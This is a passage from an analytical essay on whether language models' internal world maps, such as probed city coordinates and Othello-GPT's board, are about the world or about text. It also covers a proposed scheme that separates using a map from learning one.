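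The closest experiment that Williams discusses is in *More than Correlation* (2023), by Chen, Gan and colleagues. They trained probes to read latitude and longitude from two language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They then moved each city's activation closer to or further from the one the probe associated with the city's true coordinates. Moving it further made the models much worse at naming the city's country. Moving it closer helped only slightly, perhaps because the models were already near their best.

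This is evidence that the models use something that varies with location. But Chen and colleagues didn't adjust the match with the text, so the experiment can't show whether the match with the world or the match with the text mattered. They also scored answers against the facts, although both models had learned only from prediction tasks. By Williams's standard, they should have measured how probable the answers were in text.

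### Using a map and making one

Even if such a test showed that a model's map was about the world, the model might be unable to make another. Wu's two systems with the same map of six places differed in exactly this ability. Wu turns this into a more general scheme, in which each kind of evidence supports one claim about a system and leaves a further claim open:

| What the evidence shows | What it leaves open |
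|---|---|
| The system recognises the same thing in different forms | Whether it can learn new distinctions |
| It applies a map or rule to new questions | Whether it can discover the map or rule |
| It learns a map or rule from a full description | Whether it can learn one from observations |
| It learns from observations that someone supplies | Whether it can choose useful observations |
| It retains what it learned across one kind of interruption | Whether it retains it for longer or in other conditions |

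Wu illustrates the middle rows with 16 devices, one for each possible combination of a trigger, a gate, a shield and a charge. One of six rules determines which devices belong to a category, and six well-chosen examples are enough to identify the rule. A system might be able to apply any rule stated in words but unable to work one out from examples. Another might learn perfectly from those six examples but waste its own questions by repeatedly asking about the device with none of the four features, which every rule excludes.

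The edits to Othello-GPT's board belong in the second row of the table. They show that the network applies its board when predicting moves, but not that it could infer the rules of another game from examples. Training produced the board, but Wu distinguishes the training process from the finished network. The same distinction applies to Llama 2's map of cities, which also formed during training.

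A network with fixed weights may still learn within a prompt, because its activations can change. A model that reads "Poland has moved its capital to Kraków" and then answers "Kraków" has learned from a description. If it reads only that the parliament and the embassies have moved there, it has to work out the change from evidence. Lepori and colleagues used hidden grids as a harder test of this kind. Grids formed in the models' activations, but the models made little use of them. By Wu's definition, a system acquires a new map only if it can use that map.

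A model's failure to make maps would not show that its existing map is only about text. Most people learned where Warsaw is from maps other people made, and their knowledge is still about Warsaw.
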